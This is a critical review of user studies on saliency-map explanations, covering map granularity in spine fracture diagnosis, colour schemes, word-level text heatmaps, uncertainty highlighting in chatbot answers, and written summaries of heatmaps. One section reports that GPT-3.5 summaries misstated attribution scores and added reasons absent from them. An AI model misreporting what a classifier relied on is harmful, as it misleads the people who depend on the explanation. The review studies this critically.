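The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Famiglini and colleagues started with one accuracy value for each of 16 physicians and used random oversampling to enlarge the data to a reported sample size of 100. The added values are copies rather than independent data from more physicians, so they don't justify the standard error that 100 independent values would give, which would be √(100/16) = 2.5 times smaller than with 16. They also didn't resample the images, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only nine images per set.

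Some of the intervals are also hard to believe. An interval from resampled data should normally contain the difference found in the original data. In four of the 18 comparisons it does not, including the overall comparison of finer and coarser maps, where the observed difference of 4.1 points is below the interval of 4.5 to 5.9. Famiglini and colleagues attribute this to sampling variability, but it more likely means that oversampling changed the averages it was supposed to preserve. For the less complex cases, the interval is a tenth of a point wide, which is too narrow for a study with 16 physicians and at most nine images per kind of map.

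The finding about experience is weaker still. If the five-year cutoff split the physicians into two groups of eight, which is consistent with the reported figures, the experienced group gained about five correct answers out of 72 and the other group gained about one. Only the experienced group's gain was significant, but that does not show that the groups differ, and Famiglini and colleagues did not test the difference between them.

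### Did the finer maps inform or persuade?

The largest effect in the study is the 13.4-point lead for finer maps when the AI reported a fracture. Famiglini and colleagues' explanation is that the finer maps marked the anatomical spots that matter for recognising a fracture, so physicians could look there and see the damage themselves.

But physicians may also have become more willing to answer "fracture". A tight spot of colour on a vertebra looks like a finding, and Grad-CAM usually highlights something even when the spine is healthy. If physicians answered "fracture" 10 percentage points more often on every image, their accuracy would rise by 10 points on fractured spines and fall by 10 on healthy ones, without them getting better at telling the two apart. The reported pattern resembles this, with a gain where the AI reported a fracture and a loss where it did not. The loss was not significant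 and came from different X-rays, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A precise-looking map may instead have made physicians trust the AI more, whatever its verdict. If the AI was usually right, agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if nobody learned anything from the map. But the map should then have helped on "no fracture" verdicts too, and it did not, so this explanation fits the results less well.

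Cases where the AI was wrong would help show whether a map informs physicians, so that they notice the mistake, or persuades them to repeat it. Famiglini and colleagues knew which verdicts were wrong, and they report that physicians found the maps more useful when the AI was right. But they do not report physicians' accuracy on the wrong verdicts for each kind of map. They also describe the 13.4-point comparison in two ways, as covering all cases where the AI predicted a fracture and as covering only cases where it correctly identified one. If the second description is right, a physician who copied the AI's answers would have scored 100% on these cases.

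The confidence ratings slightly support the persuasion explanation. With semantic colours, physicians were clearly more confident when using the finer maps, but their accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. With traditional colours, accuracy rose clearly, by 5.5 points, but the change in confidence was unclear.

Heatmaps do not reliably protect experts from a wrong verdict. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, radiologists with heatmaps still made biased decisions in about one in five deliberately manipulated mammography cases. For the most experienced radiologists, the rate was about one in six. Nobody has reported these figures separately for fine and coarse maps.

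Whichever explanation is right, diagnostic accuracy does not measure how well a physician understands the network. A physician can find a fracture because a coloured spot drew attention to it, yet not know whether the network responded to the crack, the angle of the vertebra or something else nearby. The finer maps may even have helped physicians while showing less faithfully what produced the network's score. To measure understanding, Famiglini and colleagues would have needed a different task, such as asking physicians to predict the network's output for a new X-ray.

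### Other clinical studies of multi-scale maps

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Doctors Decision Support in Diagnosing Spinal Pathologies*, by Vatian, Zubanenko and colleagues, describes a system that marks bulging discs on MRI scans of the lower back and can draw a Grad-CAM map from either the last or the second-to-last layer of one of its networks. Five radiologists diagnosed borderline cases, first from the scans alone and then, on a new random selection, with the network's outline of the affected area and a Grad-CAM map. With this help, they correctly identified 91% of the diseased cases, up from 85%, and 93% of the healthy ones, up from 84%.

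Both figures rose, so the radiologists had not merely become more willing to report disease. They may still have been copying the network's outline, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the map. Vatian and colleagues also tested how the map's granularity affects diagnosis, but they held the results back for a later publication. No published user data therefore supports their conclusion that adjustable granularity "enhances diagnostic clarity".

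Frasson, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, do report user data, from seven radiologists. Their networks sort MRI scans of the lower body into healthy and affected by distal myopathy, a rare muscle disease. One of their maps combines several unit sizes in a single picture:

1. Cover a window of 56 by 56 pixels and check whether the network's verdict flips. Repeat this across the whole image.
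2. Mark every window that flipped the verdict.
3. Inside the marked areas only, repeat the test with windows half as wide, and continue down to 7 by 7 pixels.
4. Add up the marks from all sizes, so that a spot that mattered at every size gets the highest score.

The result is easy to explain to a user, since a mark means that covering that area changes the network's answer. But the method often found no such area. For one network, no 56-pixel window changed the classification in 109 of the 171 images it had classed as affected. Even windows of 200 by 200 pixels, which cover most of the image, did not change it in 81 of them.

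Frasson and colleagues also made combined maps by averaging the scores of several methods within square blocks and keeping the regions that enough of the methods supported. The radiologists (six residents and one specialist with nine years of experience) chose their preferred map for each image and rated it. They agreed little, and at most three of the seven chose the same map for any image. Residents tended to prefer broad highlighted areas, while the specialist preferred small, precise ones.

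That matches Famiglini and colleagues' result on experience but adds little support for it. Only one specialist took part, a preference doesn't show that diagnosis improved, and all the test images came from two people, one healthy and one affected.

The study also gives slight evidence that the maps don't persuade users. In five cases, a radiologist had made the wrong diagnosis and the AI had the right one, and none of the radiologists changed their mind after seeing the maps. However, changing a diagnosis already given may be harder than forming one with the map in view, as the physicians in Milan did.

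### The same scores in different colours

A map's colours can matter as much as its granularity. In the fracture study, physicians with traditional colours were 4.9 points more accurate overall than those with semantic colours (adjusted p = .001). The gap was 8.3 points for the finer maps and 5.6 for the coarser ones, though the gap for the coarser maps was not significant after correction. The surgeons who suggested the semantic colours had expected them to work better, because the colour shows the verdict at a glance.

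These numbers contain an error. Every physician saw nine images with each kind of map, so the overall gap should be halfway between 8.3 and 5.6, or about 7 points, but Famiglini and colleagues report 4.9.

The comparison of colour schemes also has weaknesses that the comparison of layers does not. Different people used the two schemes, so one or two especially skilled physicians in the traditional group could have produced part of the gap. The traditional group also read the AI's verdict as text, while the semantic group had to work it out from the colour of the map. A physician who forgot which colour meant "fracture" would lose points however well the colours showed importance. Famiglini and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for the gap, that physicians are used to red and blue gradients.

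Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, controlled the drawing more strictly. They took Grad-CAM maps of ordinary photographs and drew each one in three ways:

- as a mask, which shows only the parts of the photograph above a chosen score
- as contour lines, like those on a hiking map
- as a continuous heatmap.

Each of 90 people saw only one of the three. In every trial they looked at nine versions of the same map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and selected all those that captured the object in the photograph.

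The kind of drawing made little difference when the map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, especially with contours and heatmaps. Zhao and colleagues measured fit as the area the map and the object share, divided by the total area they cover. Raising this fraction by 0.3 added about 2.6 accepted versions with contours, 2.4 with heatmaps and 1.3 with masks. The increase was probably smaller with masks because a mask shows a region with a middling score as plainly as one with a top score, so viewers can't discount the lower-scoring region.

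In the comparison by Kares and colleagues, the way the maps were drawn may therefore by itself have led participants to interpret the Grad-CAM maps more generously than the mask-like LIME maps. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly in the number of versions accepted, although people found contours more mentally demanding. For this task, five contour levels apparently conveyed about as much as a continuous scale.

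People were also more forgiving of maps that were too large than of maps that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the highlighted area spilled over the edges of the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. If this holds for other methods, coarse maps have an unfair advantage, because large cells tend to spill over edges, whereas a fine map may mark only a few scattered details. Zhao and colleagues could not test this because they used only Grad-CAM. A good fit also does not show what the network relies on.

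In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied only the colours of the heatmaps to test CUE, their model of how people perceive, comprehend and then interpret an explanation. Each of 455 crowd workers saw 16 pictures with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME and judged whether the AI's prediction was correct. Every worker saw two colour schemes that run from blue to red and a third, Cividis, that is designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

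Workers were right 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, yet their average confidence was 73%. If the reported rates treat "correct" as the positive answer, workers accepted about 70% of the AI's right predictions and 67% of its wrong ones.

Labarta and colleagues conclude that colours affect how people experience a heatmap but not how well they perform. The evidence on performance is weak. When nearly everyone is guessing, no colour scheme can make performance much worse, and a small improvement is easy to miss. Their published tests also compare workers with and without visual impairments within each colour scheme, rather than comparing the schemes with each other.

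The 78 workers who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others, found the task harder and felt less efficient. Surprisingly, the gap appeared larger with Cividis than with one of the ordinary blue-to-red schemes. But the figures for the separate schemes are inconsistent. With the same number of people in each comparison, a larger gap should have a smaller p-value, and for confidence and effort the table shows the reverse. Some comparisons must include far fewer people than the table lists, so the ranking of the colour schemes is uncertain, although the overall gap in confidence and effort is clear.

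## Text: importance shown word by word and read in phrases

A heatmap of a sentence usually shows each word's attribution by the colour behind it. But people read words in groups, and they seem to read coloured words in groups too.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked people how important a coloured word was to a model. The answers depended partly on things other than the colour, such as the length of the word. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) reported a linked experiment in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. The colour of the next word also changed the answers, and its effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase.

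### Ratings of scores that no model produced

Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don.", with redder shading on words that had supposedly mattered more. The workers believed that the shading came from an AI that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

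In fact there was no model, and a computer drew random scores for the words, with new ones for every participant. This separates people's interpretation of a heatmap from its faithfulness to a model. If people rate long words highly on a real heatmap, they may be overrating them, or long words may matter more to the model and so have deeper colours. With random scores, a long word is no more likely to be deep red than a short one. If it still gets a higher rating than a short word of the same colour, the difference must come from how people read the display.

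The design also works even though nobody knows which number from 1 to 7 is the correct rating for a given shade of pink, because Schuff and colleagues only had to check whether equally red words got systematically different ratings.

Random maps have the drawback of often looking absurd. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, unsure why a full stop would matter. People may rely more on their own opinions when a map makes no sense than when it looks plausible, so the results may overstate what happens with real explanations.

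### What the statistical model estimates

Simply comparing average ratings for long and short words would be misleading, because other things differ too. Some participants give high ratings to everything, for example. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted a generalised additive mixed model, which describes each rating as the result of a hidden impression of importance:

impression = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

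Each f is a smooth curve, and the fitting procedure estimates its shape from the ratings. Unlike a straight line, a curve can rise and then fall. The procedure also penalises curves that the data don't support, and can flatten them to zero. The model is "additive" because it sums these curves, "mixed" because it adjusts for individual participants and sentences, and "generalised" because it converts the hidden impression into a rating. It estimates six cut-offs that divide the impression into seven ratings, so the change in impression needed to move from 1 to 2 can differ from that needed to move from 6 to 7. Schuff and colleagues also included terms for pairs of factors, in case the effect of word length depends on colour.

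The curve for word length shows how the impression changes with length when the other factors stay the same. A significant result means the curve is unlikely to be flat. It doesn't show how large the effect is in points on the 1 to 7 scale, because the curve is on the hidden scale and the cut-offs are unevenly spaced.

### Which properties changed the ratings

Colour had by far the strongest effect, and people rated redder words higher across almost the whole range. So they did read the map, but several other properties also raised or lowered their ratings.

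Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think they rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes behind them. They have no settled explanation for the fall.

Participants gave words lower ratings in longer sentences. A longer sentence usually contains more shades, so readers may be less sure which one represents the maximum. A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence. For instance, one participant gave a light pink "Best" a 2 because the other words were darker. Readers can therefore interpret the same score differently in different sentences.

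Words with strongly positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than more neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people were partly answering the easier question of which words would matter to them if they were judging the review, a bias known as attribute substitution.

Ratings also rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences, perhaps because they held back high ratings until they knew how red the words could get. Ratings were still rising at the last sentence. Someone who has seen five maps may therefore read a given colour differently from someone who has seen a hundred.

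Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI. Colour, word length, sentence length and repetition again had significant effects. This time the effect of word length levelled off at around 15 characters instead of reversing, and the effect of repetition levelled off about halfway through. Capitalised words also got higher ratings, as did some words, including "today" and "one", because of their grammatical roles.

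### Bar charts and corrected colours

In a third experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies on 60 new participants. Each participant rated 50 sentences shown as an ordinary heatmap, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts, for a total of 9,000 ratings. The scores now came from applying integrated gradients to a real sentiment classifier. This method adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank one to the actual sentence.

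The bar chart gave each word a bar in an area separate from the text. Every word had the same space regardless of length, and the top and bottom of the area marked fixed scores of 1 and 0. With bars, the curve for word length was flat, so they removed the length bias. This supports the idea that the coloured area had caused it. But ratings still depended on how a word ranked within its sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed end points to prevent.

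Colour correction uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people will overrate or underrate. A program then makes the overrated words paler and the underrated words redder, repeating this in small steps to reduce the predicted bias. In three example sentences, the predicted bias fell by between 84% and 100%, but this reduction was not measured on people.

When people used the corrected maps, their ratings no longer changed over the course of the experiment. Schuff and colleagues count this as a success, but a weak one, since repetition had no significant effect on the ordinary heatmaps in this experiment either. Word length still distorted the ratings just as much, though in a different way. The correction also raised ratings overall, while bars lowered them, and neither remedy fixed most of the other biases.

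Correcting the colours also means that a reader who takes them literally, as a trained user might, will get the wrong scores. Bars avoid this problem because they leave the scores unchanged.

### How "New" affects the rating of "York"

Jacovi and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to study neighbouring words. They took 150 sentences from Wikipedia, because encyclopedia text contains many fixed phrases, and told participants that an AI was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. The word colours again showed random scores for 64 participants. Another 36 saw SHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values, computed for a real language model.

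Their statistical model kept the earlier factors and added the difference in colour between the rated word and each neighbour. It had separate terms for left and right neighbours, and for neighbours inside and outside the same phrase. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged directly together in the sentence's grammar and ranked in roughly the top eighth of word pairs for how strongly they are associated in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" qualify. "Has been" is also strongly associated but fails the grammatical test.

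Suppose a participant has to rate the importance of "York" in a sentence about a company that has had its headquarters in New York since its stock market launch. "York" is medium pink. If "New" is deep red, the participant may rate "York" higher than its own colour would suggest, and if "New" is pale, lower. This is assimilation, where the rating moves towards the neighbour's colour. In the opposite effect, contrast, the rating moves away from it. For example, if the next word, "since", is deep red, "York" may seem less important.

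| Neighbour of the rated word | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation if the rated word has a medium score (p = .038) | no significant effect (p = .49) |
| Left, outside the phrase | contrast (p = .002) | no significant effect (p = .37) |
| Right, same phrase | no significant effect (p = .58) | assimilation if the rated word has a low score, contrast if it has a medium one (p = .01) |
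| Right, outside the phrase | contrast (p = .049) | no significant effect (p = .06) |

With random scores, the colour of "New" significantly affected the rating of "York", but the colour of "York" did not significantly affect the rating of "New". With SHAP scores, the pattern was reversed. None of the four kinds of neighbour had a significant effect in both experiments.

The SHAP experiment showed assimilation and contrast again, and Jacovi and colleagues say it confirmed both effects and the difference between left and right neighbours. But the effects appeared in different places than they had with random scores, so the experiment doesn't confirm any particular rule about when they appear. The researchers suspect the results differ because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores are independent. The SHAP group was also little more than half the size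 of the random-score group, so it was more likely to miss a real effect.

Some individual results are also fragile. A strict correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to .0125. Contrast from left neighbours with random scores would still be significant, as would the effect of right neighbours in the same phrase with SHAP scores, but assimilation from "New" to "York" would not. Jacovi and colleagues tried other definitions of a phrase and found similar patterns for random scores, so their definition is unlikely to have produced the result. However, all these checks used the same ratings.

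Their explanation comes from psychology. People tend to judge parts as similar when they attend to the whole, and to notice differences when they attend to details. A phrase like "New York" might encourage attention to the whole, while unrelated neighbouring words might encourage attention to details. This fits the random scores well, but with SHAP scores a neighbour in the same phrase could also produce contrast. A simpler cause of some of the contrast may be that a patch of colour tends to look paler next to a darker one.

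The earlier biases were only partly stable. Apart from colour, only word length had a significant effect in all five sets of ratings in the two papers. Repetition had a significant effect in four sets and sentence length in two, neither of them on the Wikipedia sentences. Jacovi and colleagues say they reproduced the effect of capitalisation with both kinds of scores, but their table shows no significant effect with SHAP scores (p = .71).

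### What this means for larger units

Readers group words into phrases even when a saliency map colours each word separately. When they rate how important "York" is, for example, they may partly be rating "New York". Colouring 15 words separately therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will take in 15 separate scores.

Grouping words can be reasonable, though. In a real model, the effect of "York" may well depend on "New", since "New York" and "York" are different places. A reader who treats the two words as one unit could understand the model's behavior more accurately than the separate scores describe it. Random scores can't show whether this happens, because they don't come from a model.

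One participant in the 2022 experiment, asked to rate the word "it" in the phrase "care of it", remarked that "it" means nothing outside the phrase. But the participant said the uncoloured gaps between the words suggested that the AI was judging "it" by itself, and gave the word a 7. So a display can also discourage people from grouping words, even when grouping them would make sense.

Neither experiment tested whether giving "New York" a single score and colour might solve the problem, so they don't show that people would read phrase-level scores correctly. A single colour would stop "New" from changing the rating of "York", but the phrase's neighbours could still make it look more or less important. The phrase would also have a larger coloured area than either word, which may have inflated the ratings of longer words. Researchers could test this with a small change to the experiment, by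 colouring whole phrases with random scores, asking people to rate the phrases, and checking whether length and neighbours still affect the ratings.

Phrases also can't express every connection between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of highlighting: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. (A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes as a unit.) In a fact-checking task, the name "Rodney" might appear in both the claim and the evidence, and the model's prediction could depend on the match. Separate scores for the two mentions don't show the match, and neither does a score for a phrase of adjacent words. Scoring every pair of tokens can show it, but the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 50 tokens needs 2,500 scores. Sun compared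 the three kinds with automated measures, which leaves open whether people can make sense of so many pairs.

### Words, phrases and whole answers from chatbots

As of October 2026, no published user study seems to compare attributions shown by token, phrase and sentence. Researchers have compared these units in the answers of large language models, but the colours show how accurate a passage is or how uncertain the model was about it, not which parts of the input led to the answer. Even for these simpler displays, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes it as unclear how people understand and use them in everyday conversations with chatbots.

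In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer, and a source text they could take as correct. Colours from red to green showed how well each part of the answer agreed with the source, either term by term or phrase by phrase. In both experiments, participants tended to prefer colouring by phrase. In the first, 53% chose phrases and 27% chose terms.

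The effect on trust was less consistent. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the first experiment trusted the system more with coloured terms (3.54) than with coloured phrases (3.25). In the second, they trusted it more with phrases (3.53) than with terms (3.15). Both differences were significant. People in the second experiment also found the answer easier to check with phrases, while in the first the size of the units made no overall difference to how easy it was to check.

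Do and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had too many coloured terms. The answer in the first experiment had 10, while the two answers in the second had 17 and 39. If that were the reason, phrases should have had a clearly bigger advantage for the longer answer, but the advantage did not differ significantly between the two. Only about 50 people saw each answer, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Another possible reason is that the first experiment treated some groups of words, such as "musical comedy", as one term, so some of the "terms" that people trusted more were phrases. The second experiment split nearly all such groups.

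These ratings also don't show whether anyone understood the answers better. With phrase colouring, one wrong word lowers the score of the whole phrase, so the reader has to work out which word is wrong. Do and colleagues asked how easy it was to check the answer but didn't count how many errors people found.

The feeling that an answer is easy to check can be misleading. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Highlights linking facts in the question to steps in the answer made the students nearly 25% faster, but also made wrong answers more convincing. The study only compared highlights with no highlights, so it didn't test what highlight size works best.

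Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured what people decided. They gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as a colour for each word, a number for each reasoning step, or a single number for the whole answer. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

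People agreed with the model 73.0% of the time when it coloured individual words and 67.4% when it showed no uncertainty, a significant difference. The two coarser displays did not differ significantly from showing no uncertainty. With coloured words, people accepted both right and wrong answers about 6 points more often, and their accuracy did not improve.

Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step had a different effect. People clicked on links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. The size of the drop is doubtful, because Villavicencio and colleagues also report that this group clicked on links in 11.8% of cases when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With four questions of each kind, the overall rate should be about 16%, not 31.8%. People in this group also reported relying more on the AI, which is consistent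 with a drop in clicks.

The experiment can't show that granularity alone caused these effects, because the scoring method and display also varied. Word scores came from the probability the model gave each word as it generated it, while for reasoning steps and whole answers the model had to state its own uncertainty. Words were shown in a heatmap with an adjustable threshold, reasoning steps in a diagram of connected arguments, and whole answers with a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this deliberately, because each level of detail normally comes with its own method and display. But the diagram also reorganised the answer into a central claim with arguments for and against it, and one participant said they didn't check further because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". An orderly diagram might discourage people from checking even if it showed no uncertainty.

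## Written summaries in place of heatmaps

Readers of a word heatmap have to work out which coloured words belong together and which ones matter, whereas a written summary already includes those judgements. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) tested whether written summaries help people predict a text classifier's output.

The classifiers were two versions of BERT, an older language model. One labelled film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. The other sorted news articles from a collection called AG News into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Integrated gradients gave each word a score. Participants saw each text with one of four explanations:

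- a heatmap, with red for words that supported the prediction and blue for words that counted against it
- a few words extracted from the text (film reviews only)
- a template sentence, which a program filled with high-scoring words
- a short summary by GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time.

The extracted words came from a separately trained model, so only the other three explanations present the same attributions.

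The ten participants had studied computational linguistics but knew little or nothing about explanation methods. They guessed which label the classifier had chosen, then rated from 1 to 7 how helpful the explanation was for guessing and how easy it was to understand. Each participant saw 340 displays drawn from only 80 reviews and 120 articles, so everyone must have seen many texts more than once. Anyone who remembered their answer for a text could reuse it when the text reappeared with another explanation, which would make the four forms look more alike than they are.

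### How a program turns scores into a sentence

The template method needs no language model. Its program does the following:

1. Take a short window of neighbouring words and try out combinations within it. One search considers only unbroken runs of words, and another also allows gaps.
2. Average the scores in each combination, and keep it if the average exceeds a threshold based on the text's highest-scoring words. (For news articles, the program used a stricter test that also involves the standard deviation of the scores.)
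3. Add the five highest-scoring single words, join neighbouring candidates into longer phrases, and keep the phrases that account for the most attribution.
4. Insert the result into a ready-made sentence, such as "The words … and … are most important."

One review in the study contains the words "definitely" (0.75), "a" (0.14), "girl" (−0.31) and "movie" (0.15). If the threshold were 0.4, "definitely" would pass. "Definitely a" would also pass, with an average of 0.445, although "a" would fail alone. Adding "girl" would lower the average to 0.19, so the longer phrase would fail. A reader who sees "definitely a" in the summary can't tell that most of the score comes from "definitely". Averaging over superpixels hides the same kind of detail in photographs.

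### How much of the map a summary covers

Feldhus and colleagues define coverage as the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words a summary mentions:

coverage = sum of |score| over the mentioned words / sum of |score| over all words

The vertical bars mean that negative scores count as positive. In the example, the total is 0.75 + 0.14 + 0.31 + 0.15 = 1.35. A summary that mentions only "definitely" covers 0.75/1.35, or 56%. One that also mentions "girl" covers 1.06/1.35, or 79%.

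The denominator in the paper is ‖S‖, with no indication of which norm, or measure of the size of the whole list of scores, is meant. The sum of absolute values is the reading that fits "share of the total". The other common choice, the square root of the sum of squares, would be 0.84 here, so the two words would cover 127%, which is impossible.

For the user study, Feldhus and colleagues counted only positive scores. "Definitely" then covers 72% of the positive total (0.75/1.04), and "girl" adds nothing. A summary could therefore leave out the fact that "girl" counted against the prediction and still have high coverage.

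They also left out texts with coverage below 15% and texts longer than 80 tokens, to keep the task manageable. But heatmaps are hardest to read for long texts with widely spread scores, so the study may have excluded the cases where a summary helps most.

Participants predicted better when the template sentence had above-average coverage, even when they were looking at the heatmap. With heatmaps, accuracy on these texts was 94.4% for reviews and 85.3% for news, compared with 90.8% and 79.8% overall. The sentence can't have caused that improvement. One or two words probably had most of the attribution in these texts, which makes any explanation easier to use.

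### Higher ratings, mixed predictions

| Texts | Measure | Heatmap | Extracted words | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, all | Correct predictions | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| | Helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| | Ease | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Reviews, classifier wrong | Correct predictions | 74.5% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| | Helpfulness | 3.67 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 5.01 |
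| | Ease | 3.48 | 2.92 | 3.61 | 5.25 |
| News, all | Correct predictions | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| | Helpfulness | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| | Ease | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |
| News, classifier wrong | Correct predictions | 70.2% | – | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| | Helpfulness | 5.02 | – | 4.52 | 5.36 |
| | Ease | 4.84 | – | 4.84 | 5.61 |

Participants rated the GPT-3.5 summaries highest throughout. Their predictions with these summaries were the most accurate on film reviews but the least accurate on news. Feldhus and colleagues report the highest average accuracy for GPT-3.5, which is true if the two datasets are weighted equally, but GPT-3.5 and the heatmaps tie at 84.2% if every text is weighted equally.

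The evidence for template sentences is weaker than the paper suggests. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that both kinds of summary are generally easier to understand than heatmaps, but on the news dataset participants rated template sentences slightly lower than heatmaps for ease. Template sentences also didn't improve predictions on either dataset. The study had ten participants and no significance tests, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

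Nearly all the differences in participants' accuracy come from texts the classifier got wrong. These made up 25% of the reviews and 47% of the news articles, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. Whichever explanation they saw, participants predicted about 95 to 97% of the classifier's correct answers on reviews and 88 to 89% on news articles (calculated from the table).

Participants' answers on the misclassified texts also suggest that the explanations were informative. A participant who ignored the explanation and gave the true label would have mispredicted the classifier's label on all of these texts, yet participants got most of them right. However, the study had no group without explanations, and some of these texts may have been ambiguous enough to mislead both people and the classifier.

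GPT-3.5 helped on misclassified reviews but not on misclassified news, possibly because its prompt contained the classifier's label as well as the scores. Feldhus and colleagues afterwards removed the label and close synonyms from its summaries, but GPT-3.5 had also expressed doubt about the classifier's prediction for 11 of the 20 misclassified reviews. With only two possible labels, doubt reveals the answer. If a review is full of praise and the summary calls the prediction puzzling, the classifier must have predicted "negative". With the four news labels, the same hint leaves three options, and GPT-3.5 expressed doubt about only 13 of the 56 misclassified articles. Its lead on reviews may therefore owe more to this hint than to a clearer account of the scores.

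Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to predict BERT's output from the explanations alone. It was right for 92% of articles and 94% of reviews when given template sentences, but for only 69% and 81% when given GPT-3.5 summaries. They see this as confirming their doubts about GPT-3.5's faithfulness, but the comparison is probably unfair. The user study used 120 articles and 80 reviews. The GPT-3.5 figures correspond to 83 of those articles and 65 of those reviews, but the template figures don't match any whole number of texts in either set. The template sentences were probably tested on other texts, with fewer classifier errors.

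### Reasons that are not in the scores

The summaries give more direct evidence that GPT-3.5 misreported the scores. When summarizing a business article, it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. When summarizing a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that look unimportant to people, such as function words. The template program can't make the first two mistakes because it copies words from the text and selects them by score.

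GPT-3.5 also added its own explanations. In 48% of the review summaries and 90% of the news summaries, it described associations, for example that certain words go with positive emotions. Eight participants later rated such features from 1 to 5. They gave the highest ratings to material that didn't come from the saliency map, with 4.75 for summaries of the input text and 4.50 for associations. Numerical scores received 2.38.

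People often want reasons that a heatmap can't give. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a participant looking at a heatmap for a bird classifier asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" A language model can write a plausible answer to that question even if the answer isn't true of the classifier.

Suppose a classifier labels an article "Business", and the saliency map gives "oil" and "supply" high scores. A written summary might add that these words are associated with trade. The map doesn't show whether the classifier represents anything like trade, so a reader who concludes that the classifier does is over-interpreting.

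Such text plausibly encourages anthropomorphising as well, but Feldhus and colleagues measured neither error. Participants could predict "Business" correctly while having a completely wrong idea of how the classifier got there. The ratings do show that a summary can seem clear and still mislead. When participants guessed the label wrongly, they nevertheless gave the GPT-3.5 summaries 4.33 for ease on reviews and 5.10 on news, more than any other explanation. (They didn't know that they had guessed wrongly.)

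Evidence on anthropomorphising comes from studies of other systems. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) found that people saw machine-written reasons as more human-like when they matched their own thoughts. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that people rated robots that explained their moves in a board game as more human-like and lifelike, but not more intelligent or competent. The explaining robots also talked more, which alone may have produced the effect. Neither study compared a summary with a saliency map.

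*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared textual explanations with saliency maps in a simulated clinical setting with medical experts. The textual explanations led to severe overreliance on the AI, but could be helpful when combined with saliency maps, perhaps because readers could check one against the other. However, overreliance is not the same as a mistaken belief about how the model works.

### LLEXICORP: summaries of concept heatmaps

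For photographs, a summary must also name what the highlighted regions contain. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, used the language model GPT-4o to do this for a VGG16 network. An existing method selects the five feature maps that contributed most to a prediction and treats each as a "concept". For each concept, it provides a heatmap of where the feature map responded and several other photographs that activate it strongly. GPT-4o names the pattern these photographs share and explains how it relates to the picture and the prediction, then merges the five descriptions into one summary. The aim was to make concept explanations readable for non-experts, whereas other researchers use them to look for shortcuts.

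Twenty-one volunteers judged the results for eight photographs. In 78% of answers, they agreed that the concept described a visual pattern common to the example photographs. In only 61% did they agree that the description identified the highlighted areas in the original photograph, and in 26% they disagreed. Agreement on this second point was 85% for the most important concept and between 52% and 58% for the other four.

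Kůr and colleagues conclude that participants doubted whether the heatmaps showed the concepts in the right places. But the question was about the description, so participants may have trusted the heatmap and thought GPT-4o had misread it. They also had no way of knowing what the network had responded to.

The final summaries made the explanation coarser without clearly improving it, at least in people's opinion. Participants found the summaries helpful in 75% of answers, but only 33% agreed that they were more helpful than the five separate descriptions, and another 33% disagreed. Kůr and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the network's output.

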